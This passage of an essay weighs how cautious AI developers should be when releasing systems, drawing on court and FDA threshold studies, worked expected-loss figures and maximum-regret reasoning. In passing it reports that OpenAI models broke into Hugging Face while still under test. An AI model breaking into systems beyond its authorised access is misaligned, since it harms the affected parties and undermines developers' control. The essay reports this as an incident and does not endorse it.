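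Courts make another remedy possible, because they assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers use lenient judges' decisions to see how defendants behave after release when stricter judges would have detained them. AI developers also differ in strictness, but nobody assigns systems to them at random, so a difference in their incident rates could come from the systems themselves.

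Researchers can instead calculate the best and worst cases. If a developer releases 80 of 100 systems and 2 have incidents, the incident rate if all 100 had been released would be between 2% and 22%, which is too wide a range to settle most decisions.

When an outcome can't be observed, experts can also estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients separately from predictions for patients with known outcomes. An AI developer should also keep expert estimates separate from observed outcomes, because the experts may share the safety team's optimism.

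### What too much correction costs

If the factor of 3 already covered unsound arguments, holding the system back would forgo 0.3 units on average. This loss is harder to see than an incident, because nobody observes the benefits a release would have brought.

Drug regulators face the same problem. American regulators typically ask for a trial result so good that a useless drug would achieve it only 2.5% of the time. With a stricter test, they would approve fewer useless drugs with side effects, but they would also reject more drugs that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which percentage would do patients the least total harm. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

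Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives results for 25 diseases. It measures the severity of each from deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). On the same scale, the harm from a drug's side effects is 0.07 for every disease.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
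| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other 5.

Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. A conventional trial that detects 90% of effective drugs approves about 13 useless ones and rejects 50 effective ones. The trial that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend approves about 139 useless drugs but rejects only about 6 effective ones. If each useless drug approved counts as 0.07 units of harm and each effective drug rejected counts as 0.71, the total harm after the trials falls from about 36 to about 14.

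These results depend on some generous assumptions. The study assumes that half the drugs tested work, and it counts the full severity of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if every effective drug were a cure. If a drug for pancreatic cancer relieved only a tenth of the burden, the best figure would probably be closer to the 4.5% that the study gives for a rare pneumonia with a severity of 0.07. A more lenient test might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs.

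The study still shows that the same level of caution can be too strict for one decision and too lenient for another. It doesn't show that AI developers are too cautious, because a dying patient can choose to accept the risk of a useless drug, while most of the people an AI incident would harm had no say in the release.

How much a developer loses by delaying a release also depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Amodei was defending the company against a critic, so he had a reason to emphasise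 the sacrifice.

If a less careful rival gains ground because the developer holds back, holding back is worth less than zero. In the worked decision, releasing the system to everyone loses 0.09 units on average. If holding it back raised the chance of an equally bad incident elsewhere by 0.1 percentage points, that would lose about 0.1 units on average, and releasing would be slightly better. However, only the risk added by holding back counts, so a dangerous system that the rival would release anyway doesn't affect the comparison. An early release could also add risk by making rivals hurry.

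Amodei argues that restraint can influence rivals in the other direction, by showing that responsible practices are possible (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the delay evidently didn't alarm them.

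Holding a system back also doesn't remove all of its risk. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. If staff keep using a system withheld from the public, part of the 0.69% risk remains, and only the rest counts against releasing it. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic addressed this for one of its models by limiting internal use as well.

One harmless system can't show that a threshold was too strict. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019, and it proved harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi considers the concern reasonable given that OpenAI didn't yet know what the model could do.

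### How much caution to add

One view is that the developer should correct only for bias, because the loss of 99 units already expresses how bad an incident would be. Anyone who thinks an incident would be worse can argue for a larger loss, and others can question that judgment. A general safety margin is harder to question because nobody has to say what it is for. If a board added one by halving the corrected threshold to 0.30%, without believing that incidents were worse, it would reject systems with a risk of 0.4% and give up an average of 0.2 units each time.

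The reason for a further margin is that a developer that holds a system back can release it later, but can't undo a catastrophe. Suppose that waiting three months would lose a tenth of the corrected benefit and reveal whether the safety argument was sound. If the chance of an unsound argument were only 1%, the system would pass the 0.60% threshold, but releasing it now would gain 0.1 units on average, while waiting would gain 0.24. The developer should release the system immediately only if the system's risk is below about 0.36%.

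This margin disappears if the developer would learn nothing by waiting, or could release the system and withdraw it before any serious harm occurred. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

Some people would go further when the possible loss is extreme. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a large enough harm deserves attention even at a low probability. One objection is that this would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed a terrible enough outcome. With a loss of a million units, the threshold in the example would be 0.00006%, and hardly any safety argument could be reliable enough to meet it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection only if those contested estimates are roughly right, and it doesn't settle how large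 a margin should be.

Other people distrust numerical thresholds altogether, and the worked decision partly supports them. Changing the factor from 3 to 2 reverses the answer, and a team that wants approval could easily find a reason to change it. A developer can also decide sensibly without a number. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the authorised scope and giving up too easily on difficult tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A probability of harm would have added little to that judgment, because OpenAI had seen the fault directly.

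Probability estimates are more useful when the tests find no fault and the board has to decide how far to trust those results. If it releases the system without stating a probability, it is still judging that the risk is low enough, but it leaves no forecast to check.

But the developer doesn't need a precise probability. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2022) uses maximum regret, the largest possible shortfall from the best choice, to evaluate medical decisions based on estimated probabilities. Suppose the developer is sure only that the risk is between 0.1% and 2%.

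| Choice | Average result if the risk is 0.1% | Average result if the risk is 2% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +0.50 | −1.39 | 1.49 |
| Release to partners only | +0.29 | +0.10 | 0.21 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The limited release has the lowest maximum regret unless the top of the range exceeds about 8%, in which case holding back does. The developer can therefore choose without settling whether the correction factor is 2 or 3. However, the developer still needs a credible upper limit on the risk and good reason to believe that limiting access would reduce the loss as much as it assumes.
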